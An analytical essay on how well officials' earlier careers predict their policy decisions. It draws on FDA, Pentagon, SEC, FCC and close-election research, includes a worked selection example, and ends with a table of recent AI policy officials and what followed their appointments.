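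Some senators opposed Califf because of his work with drug companies. In 2016 the drug center's director, Janet Woodcock, approved eteplirsen, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease, over her reviewers' objections. Califf declined to overturn this seemingly lenient decision, but it was Woodcock who had made it, and she had worked at the agency for some 30 years. In 2023 Califf and the FDA's chief scientist ordered the withdrawal of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, after a large trial failed to confirm that it worked. This was much closer to what Califf had argued for as a researcher than to what his critics expected.

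Tidmarsh's case shows that an official's ties to particular people in an industry can be hostile. In September 2025 he publicly questioned the benefits of a kidney drug made by Aurinia Pharmaceuticals, whose chairman was a former business associate. He resigned in November, as Aurinia sued him, alleging he had acted out of a grudge. Tidmarsh denied wrongdoing. A forecaster who had coded him as a "former drug executive" would have expected him to be lenient with companies and had no reason to look for old disputes.

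Prasad had been one of the best-known academic critics of the FDA for approving drugs on weak evidence. When he published the study of departing reviewers, he told *The Scientist* that the prospect of a job in industry "may make you more likely to want to be agreeable". After he took over the biologics center in May 2025, the FDA said it would want new randomised trials before approving updated COVID-19 vaccines for healthy younger people. It also turned down several cell and gene therapies. Yet he and the commissioner, Marty Makary, proposed an easier route to approval for treatments made for one or a handful of patients, which most readers of his work would not have predicted.

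Prasad's views were still a much better guide to his decisions than his employer was. Califf had also been a professor of medicine, so classifying officials as "academic" would have put the two men in the same group. Prasad, like Paul Atkins at the SEC, had taken positions on the questions he would later decide. It is harder to forecast the decisions of someone who has written only about the general promise or danger of AI.

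Even clear views matter only while the official can act on them. In July 2025, after several patients had died, the FDA asked the company Sarepta to stop shipping its gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. Allies of the president attacked Prasad, who left within days but was back in less than two weeks. By June 2026 he had left for good and Karim Mikhail was the center's acting director. By then the center's gene therapy office had become a "battleground" over how flexible the FDA should be, according to *Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down* (Gardner, 2026).

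The commissioner's office has also been unstable. Makary resigned in May 2026, and his temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective 4 December, according to *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026). Sara Brenner, a White House policy aide, took over as acting commissioner. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

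ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) introduced Brenner by her ties to the White House and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The White House and Kennedy can replace an acting head at any time, so those ties are probably more useful for forecasting than a list of her former employers.

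## Defense: veterans, contractors and the use of force

Defense officials have often served in the military or worked for an arms maker. Military service might affect when a country fights and how hard, while a job at Boeing or Raytheon might affect what the Pentagon buys and from whom. Some officials have done both, so a forecaster who codes an official as "from defense" can't tell which prediction to make.

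### Veterans in government

*Speak Softly and Carry a Big Stick?* (Gelpi and Feaver, 2002) found that from 1816 to 1992, the United States was less likely to start militarised disputes, in which one state threatens or uses force against another, when the percentage of veterans in the executive branch and legislature was higher. But once it had started a dispute, it used more force when that percentage was higher.

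The pattern matches veterans' stated preferences. According to The Daily Beast's *Hagel and the Veteran Effect*, military officers and veterans in the elite supported fewer kinds of military mission than civilians who had never served, but favoured more force in the missions they did support. A forecast that a veteran will be "more hawkish" therefore can't be scored unless it is split into two claims, one about whether the country starts a dispute and another about how much force it then uses.

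The result also describes hundreds of people as a group, and a single appointment barely changes the percentage. Chuck Hagel, a wounded Vietnam veteran who became defense secretary in 2013, seemed likely to resist limited operations. That September he asked the Senate to support a limited strike on Syria because President Obama had decided to seek one.

Another problem with the data is that the percentage of veterans changes slowly. They made up roughly three-quarters of Congress in the early 1970s and make up less than a fifth now. So 177 years of records contain only a few big rises and falls, and the rises tend to follow big wars. A country that has just fought a big war has many veterans and may also be tired of fighting. If it then starts fewer disputes, researchers could credit the veterans in government for an effect of the public's mood. Statistical controls only partly help, since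 nobody has a good measure of how tired of war Americans were in, for example, 1870.

Feaver and Gelpi predicted that if veterans' numbers kept falling, Americans could expect "many more Kosovos, Haitis, and Rwandas", according to a passage quoted in a review from the Independent Institute. The numbers did keep falling, and the United States went on to fight in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The forecast seems only partly successful, because it was about humanitarian interventions. That description fits Libya reasonably well but hardly fits Afghanistan, where the attacks of 11 September 2001 explain more about the war than the retirement of veterans does.

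Evidence on individual politicians suggests a smaller effect. Tier's (2021) doctoral dissertation on votes and bills in the House of Representatives between 2013 and 2019 found that veterans showed "a small yet distinct behavior" on military issues. Tier also examined 44 American decisions about using force, from the Berlin airlift to the campaign against Islamic State, and found that operations were no more likely to succeed when the military got its way than when civilians did.

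### Service with and without combat

"Veteran" may be too broad a category, as "international organisation" was for central bankers. Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, collected the life histories of more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004, and separated veterans who had seen combat from those who had not. Leaders who had served without seeing combat, along with former rebels, were the most likely to start militarised disputes and wars.

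A post on the research from Cambridge University Press explains the first group as people who know the armed forces and are used to the idea of force, but have never risked dying in battle. Its example is Kaiser Wilhelm II, who led Germany into the First World War. Former rebels have taken a gamble that usually fails and won it, which may persuade them that they will win the next one. (They were presumably fond of risk to begin with, or they would not have rebelled.)

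These findings are compatible with Gelpi and Feaver's, though the two studies are not closely comparable. American veterans in Congress include many who fought and many who did not, and none of them can start a war alone, whereas Horowitz and Stam's leaders include dictators who could. The American result may depend on many of the veterans having seen combat, in which case it would weaken as wars become rarer or involve fewer soldiers. The percentage of members who are veterans can't show this because it doesn't separate those who fought from those who did not.

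Jimmy Carter is an exception. He spent seven years as a naval officer without seeing combat, so the code would mark him as dangerous, yet he was among the more cautious recent presidents in using force. Exceptions like this should be common even if the pattern is real, because leaders rarely start serious disputes. Suppose, for illustration, that a typical leader has a 3% chance of starting one in a given year, and that service without combat doubles it. A leader with that background would still have a 94% chance of not starting one that year.

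### Whether the danger came first

Countries don't choose leaders at random. A state with a hostile neighbour is likely to have conscription, so more of its politicians will have served, and it is likely to have more disputes whoever is in charge. Comparing leaders of the same country removes lasting differences between countries, but it does not account for cases where voters or a junta choose a soldier because they expect conflict.

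The comparison between leaders who fought and leaders who served without fighting is more convincing, because luck played a large part in who saw combat. An American drafted in 1943 was far more likely to fight than one drafted in 1955, and neither had much choice. Even so, volunteers can seek or avoid combat, and men born 12 years apart differ in other ways.

A cleaner test would use unexpected deaths in office, as Jones and Olken did to study economic growth, and look at cases where, for example, a combat veteran died and someone who had never fought took over. There are probably too few such cases to learn much about something as rare as war.

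Even if the danger came before the general was chosen, an outsider who hasn't noticed the threat can still infer it from the choice, though someone who has read the intelligence on the neighbour's army learns little from it. All this concerns the people who decide whether to use force. In the United States that is the president, while a defense secretary can advise and delay.

### What investors expect from an appointment

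Officials who have worked for arms makers might favour their old employers, and the best-known evidence on this comes from the stock market. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) traced the careers of everyone in a Senate-confirmed Defense Department post under presidents from George H. W. Bush to Obama, looking for anyone who had been a director, executive, adviser or employee of a listed company in the two years before their appointment. The search produced 85 usable pairings of an appointee with a company, involving 58 people.

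For each one, they estimated how the company's shares usually moved with the market and then calculated how much better or worse the shares did on the day of the announcement:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here R is the return on the company's shares that day, Rₘ is the return on the market, and α and β describe the usual relationship between them. AR, the abnormal return, is the part of R that this relationship doesn't explain. It averaged 0.82%, or $82 million for a company worth $10 billion.

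Share price reactions varied considerably around the average, and the most common was close to zero. Shares rose more when the post was senior and when the news was a surprise. The average rise was 1.20% across the 39 surprise announcements, which implies about 0.5% for the other 46. The effect disappeared when Luechinger and Moser repeated the analysis with false announcement dates weeks or months earlier.

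As when Obama chose Geithner for the Treasury, investors apparently expected an arms executive's appointment to benefit one company rather than the whole industry. The rise in share prices was only slightly smaller after Luechinger and Moser adjusted for the movement of each company's industry, and the journal version of their paper (2014) found no effect on the shares of close competitors. The Wall Street Journal, by contrast, called the expected promotion of Gordon England, a former senior executive at General Dynamics, to deputy secretary "good news for the defense industry".

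What such a rise measures is a change in expected profits. If investors already thought an appointment likely, much of its value was in the price before the announcement. We can write the rise as

rise = (q − p) × V

where p is the probability investors gave the appointment before the news, q is the probability afterwards and V is what they think the tie is worth. If an announcement moves the probability from 60% to 90% and the shares go up by 0.82%, then V is 0.82 / 0.3, or about 2.7% of the company's value. In practice p and q are hard to observe. Koch, Luechinger and Moser (2024), in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, got them from betting markets on the cabinets of Trump's first term and of Biden. Shares in companies tied to the nominees rose strongly, while shares in companies tied to the runners-up fell modestly.

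As with Geithner, we can't infer from the prices what the officials did. Investors may expect a company to win contracts it doesn't deserve, to hear earlier about what the Pentagon plans to buy, or just to have an official there who understands its products. Luechinger and Moser find it hard to think of an explanation other than conflicts of interest, but an official's knowledge of the products seems a fairly ordinary one, though it would still give the company an advantage. Investors can also be wrong, because even with money at stake they rely on the same biographies as everyone else.

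Other studies of share prices are less clear. Fisman and colleagues (2006), cited by Luechinger and Moser, found that companies connected to Vice President Dick Cheney showed no significant reaction to news about his fortunes or his health. Houston and Ferris (2015), in *Does the revolving door swing both ways?*, found long-term gains for companies that hired former politicians but none for companies whose managers went into politics. That second result can be consistent with Luechinger and Moser's findings, because if investors price in the whole benefit on the first day, the shares would not be expected to keep outperforming afterwards.

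### Three secretaries from contractors

Three men with contractor ties ran the Pentagon for most of the period from 2019 to 2025. Patrick Shanahan had spent about 30 years at Boeing before he became deputy secretary in 2017 and acting secretary in January 2019. That spring the department's Inspector General investigated complaints that he had promoted Boeing and disparaged its competitors, in particular Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 fighter. The Inspector General substantiated none of the allegations in an April 2019 report, and found that Shanahan's criticisms of the F-35 concerned the programme's performance and were consistent with what other senior officials had said.

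The Pentagon's budget request that March included eight new F-15 fighters from Boeing, although the Air Force had not originally planned to ask for them. The request was consistent with a prediction that Shanahan would favour Boeing, but the Inspector General did not find that he had influenced the decision. The investigation cleared him of misconduct, but an ethics investigation isn't meant to determine whether three decades at Boeing affected how he thought about aircraft, and it can't do so.

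Mark Esper and Lloyd Austin are useful to compare because both had ties to Raytheon but served presidents from different parties. Esper, Trump's defense secretary from July 2019 to November 2020, had been the company's top lobbyist. Austin, Biden's defense secretary, was a retired general who had sat on its board. The ties differed because knowing what the company wants from the government is a lobbyist's job but not a part-time director's. Both men had also served in combat, so a forecaster could have predicted restraint in starting conflicts from their military service and generosity to Raytheon from their ties to the company.

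Under Austin, the Pentagon placed large orders for Raytheon's Stinger missiles to replace the thousands it had sent to Ukraine after Russia invaded in 2022. In a before-and-after comparison of Raytheon's contracts, this effect of the war would look like an effect of Austin's former seat on the company's board. Comparing Raytheon's share of the orders that several companies could have filled would be more informative, but three secretaries are too few to learn much even from that.

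### What recusal changes

The ethics pledges of Obama, Biden and Trump in his first term required appointees to recuse themselves for two years from matters involving a former employer, leaving those decisions to someone else. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed Esper at his confirmation hearing to extend his recusal from Raytheon's business, and he refused. Austin agreed to a recusal of four years, effectively a full presidential term.

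These rules mostly apply to "particular matters involving specific parties", such as a contract, a claim or an investigation. They generally don't stop an official from deciding whether the country needs more fighters or more submarines, or how much risk contractors should bear for cost overruns. So if Austin kept his promise, he was much less likely to steer a contract to Raytheon, but no less likely to see procurement the way contractors do.

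Luechinger and Moser report that Thomas White, secretary of the army under George W. Bush, pushed to privatise the utilities on army bases, first as an executive at the energy company Enron and again once he was running the army. He could have recused himself from every decision about Enron and still pursued a policy that suited companies like it.

Recusal makes forecasting harder because it weakens the firm-specific prediction but not the sector-wide one, which had less support in the studies of SEC reviewers and FDA advisers.

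Officials do not always have to recuse themselves, however. Donald Winter went from Northrop Grumman to secretary of the navy and obtained a waiver that let him take part in decisions about his former employer. William Lynn, a former Raytheon executive, received a waiver on the day Obama tightened the rules. James Roche, another former Northrop Grumman executive, was the air force secretary responsible for choosing the winner of the F-35 competition, and his old company was a main partner on the winning team. This doesn't show that he chose badly, but a forecaster needs to read the ethics agreement and look for waivers before assuming that a tie no longer matters.

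The rise in share prices is also hard to explain if investors expected recusal to work perfectly. They may have expected waivers, or thought that a deputy who takes over a decision would be influenced by the boss's ties to a former employer.

### Who wins the contracts

Far more is known about people who leave the Pentagon for industry. *Slowing the Pentagon's Revolving Door* (2026) cites a 2021 GAO report that found about 1,700 former senior officials had taken jobs in the arms industry within five years of leaving the government. In *Brass Parachutes*, the watchdog group POGO counted 645 cases in 2018 in which one of the 20 largest contractors employed a former official, officer, member of Congress or senior congressional staffer. Nearly 90% of the cases involved lobbyists. The number of people is smaller than 645, since one lobbyist can work for several contractors.

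These are outgoing ties, and an appointee's past predicts them only weakly, as at the health department. Luechinger and Moser's table of careers implies that about 27% of appointments from private companies (excluding law and consulting firms) ended with a move to a private company, compared with about 16% of all other appointments.

Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, checked whether 420,153 people in top corporate jobs at 12,869 companies had previously worked at any of 187 federal agencies, only some of them in defense. After a company hired someone who had left an agency within the previous two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year was 74% to 87% higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. For example, a 10% chance would rise to about 18%.

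But the company's chance of winning a contract was already 75% higher in the year before the hire, so the new employee can't have caused that increase from inside the company. Either the official did the company a favour and got a job in return, or the company hired someone because it was already doing more business with the agency. Emery and Faccio lean towards the second explanation, partly because the earlier increase was not linked to the most powerful officials, such as presidential appointees. Companies that hired people who had been out of government for longer saw no increase in contracts.

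These hires also seem to cost the government money. Companies became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts afterwards, and the price increases they obtained were 24% larger. Most of this happened in simpler contracts, which should need less renegotiation.

Studies of defense contracting find similar links. *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, a study of several countries, reports that having a country's former military personnel in management raised the value of the defense contracts a company received from that country by around 40%. *The Lion's Share* examines a sudden surge in American defense spending and finds that politically connected companies, including those connected through their boards, received larger contracts, though its data can't establish cause. But Wang (2014), in *Political Connections of the Boards of Directors*, found that contractors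 with politically connected boards made smaller excess profits from the Pentagon, which would be surprising if they used their connections to overcharge it.

Very few of these studies test whether companies win more contracts after one of their people joins the Pentagon. The 2014 version of Luechinger and Moser's paper comes closest, reporting that political connections increased the volume of procurement, but "political connections" could include people who moved from government to companies as well as the reverse. Evidence from outside the military is divided. Emery and Faccio cite two old studies of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting. One linked commissioners from the industry to decisions in its favour, and the other found that their industry background was unimportant in explaining their votes.

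The evidence that officials steer contracts to former employers therefore consists mostly of share prices and episodes like Roche's. It may be enough to justify strict recusal rules, since a serious risk of favouritism is sufficient reason for them, but it justifies only a small change to a forecast. When officials such as Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, oversee the Pentagon's work on AI, a forecaster should start with which companies already hold the contracts and can do the work, then slightly raise the odds for the official's former employer if the official is allowed to take part in the decision.

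## Separating background from party and from the appointer's aims

The war in Ukraine explains Raytheon's missile orders better than Lloyd Austin's former seat on its board does. An appointer's aims are harder to observe than a war, and they can make officials' backgrounds correlate with policy even if background has no effect.

### A gap without an effect

Suppose 100 presidents each appoint the head of an agency. Half of them want deregulation. They appoint industry veterans 80% of the time, and their agencies deregulate 80% of the time. The other half appoint veterans 40% of the time, and their agencies deregulate 20% of the time. Within each group, the rate of deregulation is the same whether or not a veteran runs the agency.

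| President's aim | Agency head | Appointments | Agencies that deregulate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deregulation | Veteran | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Deregulation | Other | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Something else | Veteran | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Something else | Other | 30 | 6 | 20% |

Altogether, 60 presidents appoint veterans, and 36 of their agencies (60%) deregulate. The other 40 appoint someone else, and 14 of their agencies (35%) deregulate. A researcher with only these totals would find deregulation 25 percentage points more common under veterans.

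The gap arises because 40 of the 60 veterans work for presidents who want deregulation, compared with 10 of the 40 other appointees:

Veterans: (40/60 × 80%) + (20/60 × 20%) = 60%

Others: (10/40 × 80%) + (30/40 × 20%) = 35%

The gap disappears once an observer knows the president's aim. Under either kind of head, agencies deregulate 80% of the time if the president wants deregulation and 20% of the time if not.

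Researchers can seldom observe a president's aim, so they tend to control for party instead, but this only partly solves the problem. Suppose that 50 of the presidents are Republicans, 80% of whom want deregulation, and 50 are Democrats, 20% of whom do. The 40 Republicans who want deregulation appoint 32 veterans, and the other 10 Republicans appoint 4. On average, 73% of those 36 veterans' agencies deregulate, compared with 54% for the Republicans' other appointees. Among the Democrats' appointees, the rates are 40% and 25%. The gap within each party is still 15 to 19 points, even though background has no effect in this example. Mishra and Reshef, and Wirsching, controlled for the politics of governments when they linked financiers to deregulation, but their results could still reflect a good deal of selection.

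### How appointers choose

The example matters because there is good evidence that appointers consider policy when choosing people. *When Do You Get Economists as Policy Makers?* (Hallerberg and Wehner, 2020) examines which developed democracies put trained economists in charge of economic policy, and links the choice to circumstances such as financial crises. A country in a banking crisis will probably tighten its banking rules and eventually recover, whoever the finance minister is. If crises also bring economists into office, a simple comparison will make the economists appear responsible for both the tighter rules and the recovery.

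Selection can also make industry veterans look strict. Katic traced the careers of everyone who served on 17 US regulatory commissions between 1887 and 2000, and found evidence that commissions draw members from industry to learn how to regulate it and to win its support for new rules. If commissions do this mainly when they plan ambitious rules, veterans will tend to be in office when regulation gets tighter, even if they did nothing to tighten it.

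Central banks offer the most systematic evidence on loyalty. Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (*(In)dependent Central Banks*, 2024) examined 316 appointments of governors in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. They used biographies, press coverage and a survey of 289 academic economists to score each new governor's apparent independence from the government from 0 to 1. A governor who came straight from a ministerial post or was a known friend of the prime minister would count as less independent.

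The scores did not rise, even though many of these countries had passed laws to protect their central banks from politicians. Where a central bank gained more control over policy or its own finances, reforms meant to insulate the governor were associated with more political appointments. Ioannidou and colleagues interpret this as governments trying to regain through appointments the influence they had given up in law. The pattern was weaker under outside scrutiny, such as during an International Monetary Fund programme.

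An official's background should help a forecaster most when the post carries real discretion and the appointer has no strong wishes about policy. Important posts like this may be rare, because politicians have the most reason to choose carefully when they won't be able to give the official orders later.

The governors who had seemed more independent when appointed went on to preside over lower inflation and fewer currency crises. That suggests visible ties to the appointer can predict policy, although hindsight may have influenced the survey. An economist asked today whether a governor from the 1990s looked independent on taking office probably remembers what that governor went on to do.

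Appointers can also pressure officials once they are in office. Cain (2026), in *By Loyalty and Leverage*, distinguishes this from choosing loyal people and finds that direct meetings with presidents have influenced the Federal Reserve. A president who can influence officials this way has less need to pick someone with the right background.

Officials choose their employers too, and their politics affect the choice. Chen, Kalmenovitz and Sosyura (2026), in *The Liberal Tilt of Financial Regulators*, matched the career records of 4,500 SEC attorneys with voter files and political donations. Democrats outnumbered Republicans four to one. Democrats were 34% more likely than Republicans from the same law school class and home state to join the SEC rather than the private sector, and they stayed at the SEC longer.

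About 80% of the SEC attorneys with a known party were Democrats, so being a career SEC lawyer is partly a proxy for party. Someone who expects strict enforcement from a nominee because of their years on the agency's staff may be predicting from party without realising it.

### Votes on the same case

Members of a commission vote on the same cases, on the same day and under the same law. If former broadcasters on the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) vote differently from their colleagues, the reason cannot be that they heard different cases or served in a different decade.

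Both of the old FCC studies that Emery and Faccio cite look at commissioners' votes. *A Test of the Revolving Door Hypothesis* (Gormley 1979) linked former broadcasters to pro-industry decisions but found that party predicted votes better than broadcasting experience did. *The Dynamics of the "Revolving Door" on the FCC* (Cohen 1986) found earlier industry jobs unimportant. It also found that commissioners whom the industry later hired had been less supportive of it than the others, which fits hiring for demonstrated competence better than hiring in return for favours.

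Neither study should carry much weight alone. The FCC had seven seats at the time, so thousands of votes may come from only a few former broadcasters.

Laws that restrict the jobs officials can take after leaving office can also help isolate the effect of those jobs, because they change officials' prospects without changing their backgrounds. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) compared electricity prices in American states before and after such laws. Industrial prices grew more slowly for about three years and then returned to their earlier path, while the laws had no effect on household or commercial prices. These results are much weaker than Tenekedjieva's for insurance commissioners, who became less lenient after similar laws.

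Party is usually hard to separate from the appointer's aims, because presidents mostly appoint members of their own party. But on many commissions, the law lets one party hold no more than a bare majority of seats, so presidents have to appoint some opponents. *Partisan Balance with Bite*, a study of such rules, quotes a 2007 paper by Daniel Ho, who found that FCC commissioners' party had "robust and large predictive power" over their votes even when the appointing president's party was held constant. An official's own party can therefore improve a prediction based on the appointer alone.

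An appointee's party probably adds more to a forecast now than it once did. *Partisan Balance with Bite* uses personal campaign donations to estimate the views of 578 appointees to 23 agencies between 1979 and 2014. Jimmy Carter often found moderate Republicans for the seats he had to give to the other party, and Ronald Reagan found centrist or conservative Democrats. From the mid-1990s, appointees from the other party held that party's views. One reason may be that presidents had stopped choosing them. Brown and Candeub (2010), in *Partisans & Partisan Commissions*, report that from 1997 each party's leadership routinely picked the people for its own FCC seats. For those seats, a forecaster should treat the party's leaders, rather than the president, as the appointer.

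Brown and Candeub also studied more than 8,000 FCC orders from 1977 to 2003 and found that party mattered less than one might expect. Most decisions were unanimous. The table gives their estimates of how likely a commissioner was to support an order the chair supported, excluding disputes over the regional telephone companies.

| Commissioner | Chair from own party | Chair from other party | Difference |
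|---|---|---|---|
| All commissioners | 95.8% | 92.1% | 3.7 points |
| Andrew Barrett (Republican) | 97.5% | 96.8% | 0.7 points |
| Ervin Duggan (Democrat) | 97.6% | 97.0% | 0.6 points |
| Harold Furchtgott-Roth (Republican) | 88.4% | 82.7% | 5.7 points |
| Benjamin Hooks (Democrat) | 79.0% | 73.2% | 5.8 points |

The first President Bush appointed both Barrett, a Republican who had been a state utility regulator, and Duggan, a Democrat who had been a journalist and White House aide. But they agreed with the chair almost equally often.

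The difference between Duggan and Hooks under a chair from the other party is 23.8 points, about six times the average effect of party. Brown and Candeub conclude that commissioners' peculiarities can matter far more than party. They are probably right that individuals differ a lot, but their comparison exaggerates how much, because it compares the gap between two very different people with an average for everyone. Hooks also left in July 1977, so the data cover only his last few months. Votes also understate the role of party, because the chair can hold back orders that would split the commission.

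None of this shows whether a commissioner's earlier employers explain the personal differences, which could just as well reflect temperament, ambition or loyalty to a senator. A forecaster who knows that individuals matter still has to find something observable in advance that predicts how they will affect policy.

### Party lines at the SEC

At the SEC, party has recently been a strong predictor of commissioners' votes in contested cases. Proskauer's *Eight Enforcement Trends That Likely Will End Under a Trump SEC* (2024) counts nearly 200 administrative proceedings since June 2022 that commissioners approved 3–2 along party lines. The law firm estimates that these were about 20% of all such proceedings. In over 200 instances, the two Republicans, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, accepted a case but objected to the penalty.

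In the split cases, party would have predicted all five votes. A forecaster who expected Wall Street veterans to be lenient would have been wrong about Gary Gensler, the chair and a former Goldman Sachs partner, who led the majority for enforcement. The other 80% of proceedings had no such split to predict, and votes on whether to go to court are not public.

Peirce and Uyeda belong to the same party, and both had been counsel to Paul Atkins when he was a commissioner. Their dissents repeated many of his arguments. We can't tell how much of their agreement comes from working for him and how much from the views that led him to hire them, but the distinction hardly matters for a forecast. Proskauer used the dissents and Atkins's old speeches to predict in December 2024 that the SEC would stop bringing waves of cases over employees' messages and the registration of crypto firms. Atkins's SEC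 later disowned both kinds of case.

In *The Partisanship of Financial Regulators*, Engelberg, Henriksson and colleagues identified phrases that mark a member of Congress as a Republican or a Democrat, such as "red tape" and "climate change", and looked for them in regulators' language. By this measure, partisanship among SEC commissioners reached a record in the 2010s, while Federal Reserve governors stayed relatively nonpartisan from 1930 to 2019. The SEC changed mainly because more partisan commissioners replaced less partisan ones. A forecast that applies a party effect from one agency or decade to another could therefore be badly wrong.

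Commissioners are also only part of an agency. Chen and colleagues compared SEC defendants accused of breaking the same law, in cases from the same regional office and under the same commissioners. When the supervising attorney and the defendant supported different parties, monetary sanctions were $10.7 million higher, a difference equal to 42% of the average sanction. The SEC does not seem to assign cases by party, and the results held in comparisons between cases handled by the same attorney. More serious misconduct in the mismatched cases could still explain some of the difference, although share prices fell about equally when both kinds of case first came to light.

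The identity of the supervising attorney explained 18% to 28% of the variation in sanctions, while the chair and the regional office together explained 6% to 9%. This suggests that a new chair's background will poorly predict the size of individual penalties as long as the same staff negotiate them. The chair may still be important, because the calculation covers only cases that the SEC brought, and a chair can halve the number of cases.

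### Elections decided by a few votes

Studying close elections removes the appointer, because voters choose the official. When a business executive narrowly wins or loses against, say, a teacher, the result is nearly random, since rain on polling day could have changed it. Cities where the executive just won should otherwise resemble cities where the executive just lost, so a later difference in policy probably comes from who took office.

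Suppose m is the executive's winning margin, which is negative if the executive lost, and Y is the city's spending two years later. Researchers plot Y against m and measure the jump at zero:

effect = (average Y as m falls to 0) − (average Y as m rises to 0)

The first average comes from narrow wins and the second from narrow defeats. Landslides only help estimate the trend on each side of the cutoff. A city that elects an executive by 30 points may well want lower taxes no matter who runs it. This is the same selection problem as before, except that voters, rather than the president, choose the official.

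Straus, a political scientist, found that cities with more business owners on the council had lower taxes, but also that more conservative cities elect more former business owners. The lower taxes may therefore reflect a city's politics rather than its council members' business experience. *Business as usual* (Beach and Jones, 2016) used close council elections in California to separate the two, and found no evidence that electing a candidate with business experience affected spending, revenue, unemployment or other outcomes.

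The two studies define business experience slightly differently. Beach and Jones counted chief executives and other senior managers, according to the Public Affairs Council's *Does 'Business Experience' Result in Better Governance?*, which would leave out many owners of small shops. A council member has only one vote, and state law has capped California's property taxes since 1978. Their finding may therefore mean either that business experience doesn't change people's decisions or just that one new member can't change a city's budget.

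Mayors have more individual power, and their backgrounds do appear to affect city spending. In *Business owners and executives as politicians*, Kirkland (2021) collected the backgrounds of 3,257 candidates for mayor in 263 American cities. Nearly 32% of the mayors had been business owners or executives. Using close races, Kirkland found that electing a business owner or executive shifted spending towards infrastructure and away from programmes that redistribute income. Berry and Fowler's null result for mayors does not contradict this, because their method could miss small effects.

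In Russia, officials' business experience seems to have affected who benefited from government. In *Private Sector Policy Making*, Szakonyi (2021) studied about 33,000 mayors and legislators. Places that narrowly elected businesspeople spent more on roads and transport, with no change in spending on health or education. They did not run smaller deficits, though businesspeople often promise results like that. They also used less competitive methods to choose contractors, especially in more corrupt regions.

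In both countries, the effects appeared in how governments divided their money. A forecaster who considered only whether a businessperson would expand or shrink government could have missed them. Szakonyi's contracting result also fits the evidence from audit firms and drug companies, where ties seemed to affect particular beneficiaries more clearly than they affected overall strictness.

Close elections are an imperfect way to study how a candidate's background affects policy. If voters like business experience, an executive who only just wins probably lacks something else they value, such as experience in office. If the opponent has that experience, the executive's policies could reflect either a business background or inexperience in office. Party causes the same problem when the executives are mostly Republicans and their opponents mostly Democrats, because a narrow win then changes the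 party in power as well as the officeholder's occupation. Comparing only races between members of the same party would help, but often leaves too few races.

### From elected officials to appointees

Elected politicians are useful for studying the effect of a person's background because no appointer has chosen that background for a purpose, but they are less useful for predicting how much background will matter in an appointed post.

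An appointee's background may matter less than an elected official's, because the president can overrule or remove an appointee, while a mayor answers to voters who pay little attention to most decisions between elections. But an appointee's background could also matter more, because appointees often regulate the business they came from. A former AI executive who decides which models to test may know the people who built them, whereas a former retail executive on a city council has no particular stake in most of the budget.

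No equally good test exists for appointees. One could compare nominees whom the Senate narrowly confirmed with those it narrowly rejected, since the same president would choose the replacement. But presidents usually withdraw nominees who are going to lose, so there are very few rejections to study. The closest substitute is to study what happens when an official leaves because of unexpected death or illness. Evidence from such departures in companies cast doubt on managers' "style".

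For now, forecasters have reason from the close-election studies to expect little or no effect on broad totals, and to give more weight to predictions about where money or favours will go. They cannot use these studies to estimate the size of any effect for an AI official.

### A checklist for claims about background

When someone says that officials from industry regulate more loosely or more strictly, five checks will catch most of the problems above.

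1. Same president: the comparison should be between officials whom one president chose, or whose presidents wanted the same thing. Matching on party alone can leave most of a false gap in place.
2. Same cases: the officials should have faced the same decisions, as members of a commission do, or decisions that someone assigned without regard to their backgrounds.
3. Same period: a crisis, a war or a new statute can change policy and the kind of person in office at the same time.
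4. All officials included: a sample of famous appointees, or of those who later took jobs in industry, leaves out the people whose careers predicted nothing.
5. Null results counted: someone who cites Gormley and Kirkland should also cite Cohen, and Beach and Jones.

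## What AI officials' backgrounds predicted, and what happened

Anyone can support a theory about AI officials by picking the right examples. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, led the White House's work on AI while it removed regulations, which fits the view that people from industry deregulate. But Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, is technology chief at a Pentagon that declared an AI company a risk to its supply chain.

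A fixed rule for choosing the officials reduces this problem. The table covers the directors of the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, the two officials who led White House work on AI policy under Trump, and the four people Trump named in October 2026 to lead his AI task force.

| Official | Earlier career | Prediction it invited | Time in post | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
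| Elizabeth Kelly, testing center | White House economic adviser, financial technology executive | Cooperation with companies under Biden's AI order | February 2024 to February 2025 | Voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| David Sacks, White House AI and crypto adviser | PayPal executive, software founder, venture capitalist | Looser rules | January 2025 to March 2026, part-time | Looser rules |
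| Michael Kratsios, president's science adviser | Investment firm, US chief technology officer, data company Scale AI | Looser rules | Since March 2025 | Looser rules in 2025, some tightening in 2026 |
| Collin Burns, testing center | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Tougher tests | Days in April 2026 | Removal before he could make policy |
| Chris Fall, testing center | Research manager for the Navy, the Energy Department and the non-profit MITRE | Little change | April to July 2026 | Tests continued, public reports stopped |
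| Arvind Raman, testing center (acting) | Engineering dean at Purdue University | More openness about results | Since July 2026 | No return to public reports by early November |
| Jay Clayton, task force chair | Corporate lawyer, SEC chair, prosecutor, intelligence director | Depends on the coding | Since October 2026 | Too early to judge |
| Andrew Ferguson, task force vice chair | Lawyer for Senate Republicans, Virginia's solicitor general | Unclear | Since October 2026 (FTC chairman since January 2025) | FTC investigation of two AI developers |
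| Emil Michael, task force vice chair | Uber executive, Pentagon aide | Looser rules, more military use of AI | Since October 2026 (Pentagon since May 2025) | Pentagon's break with Anthropic |
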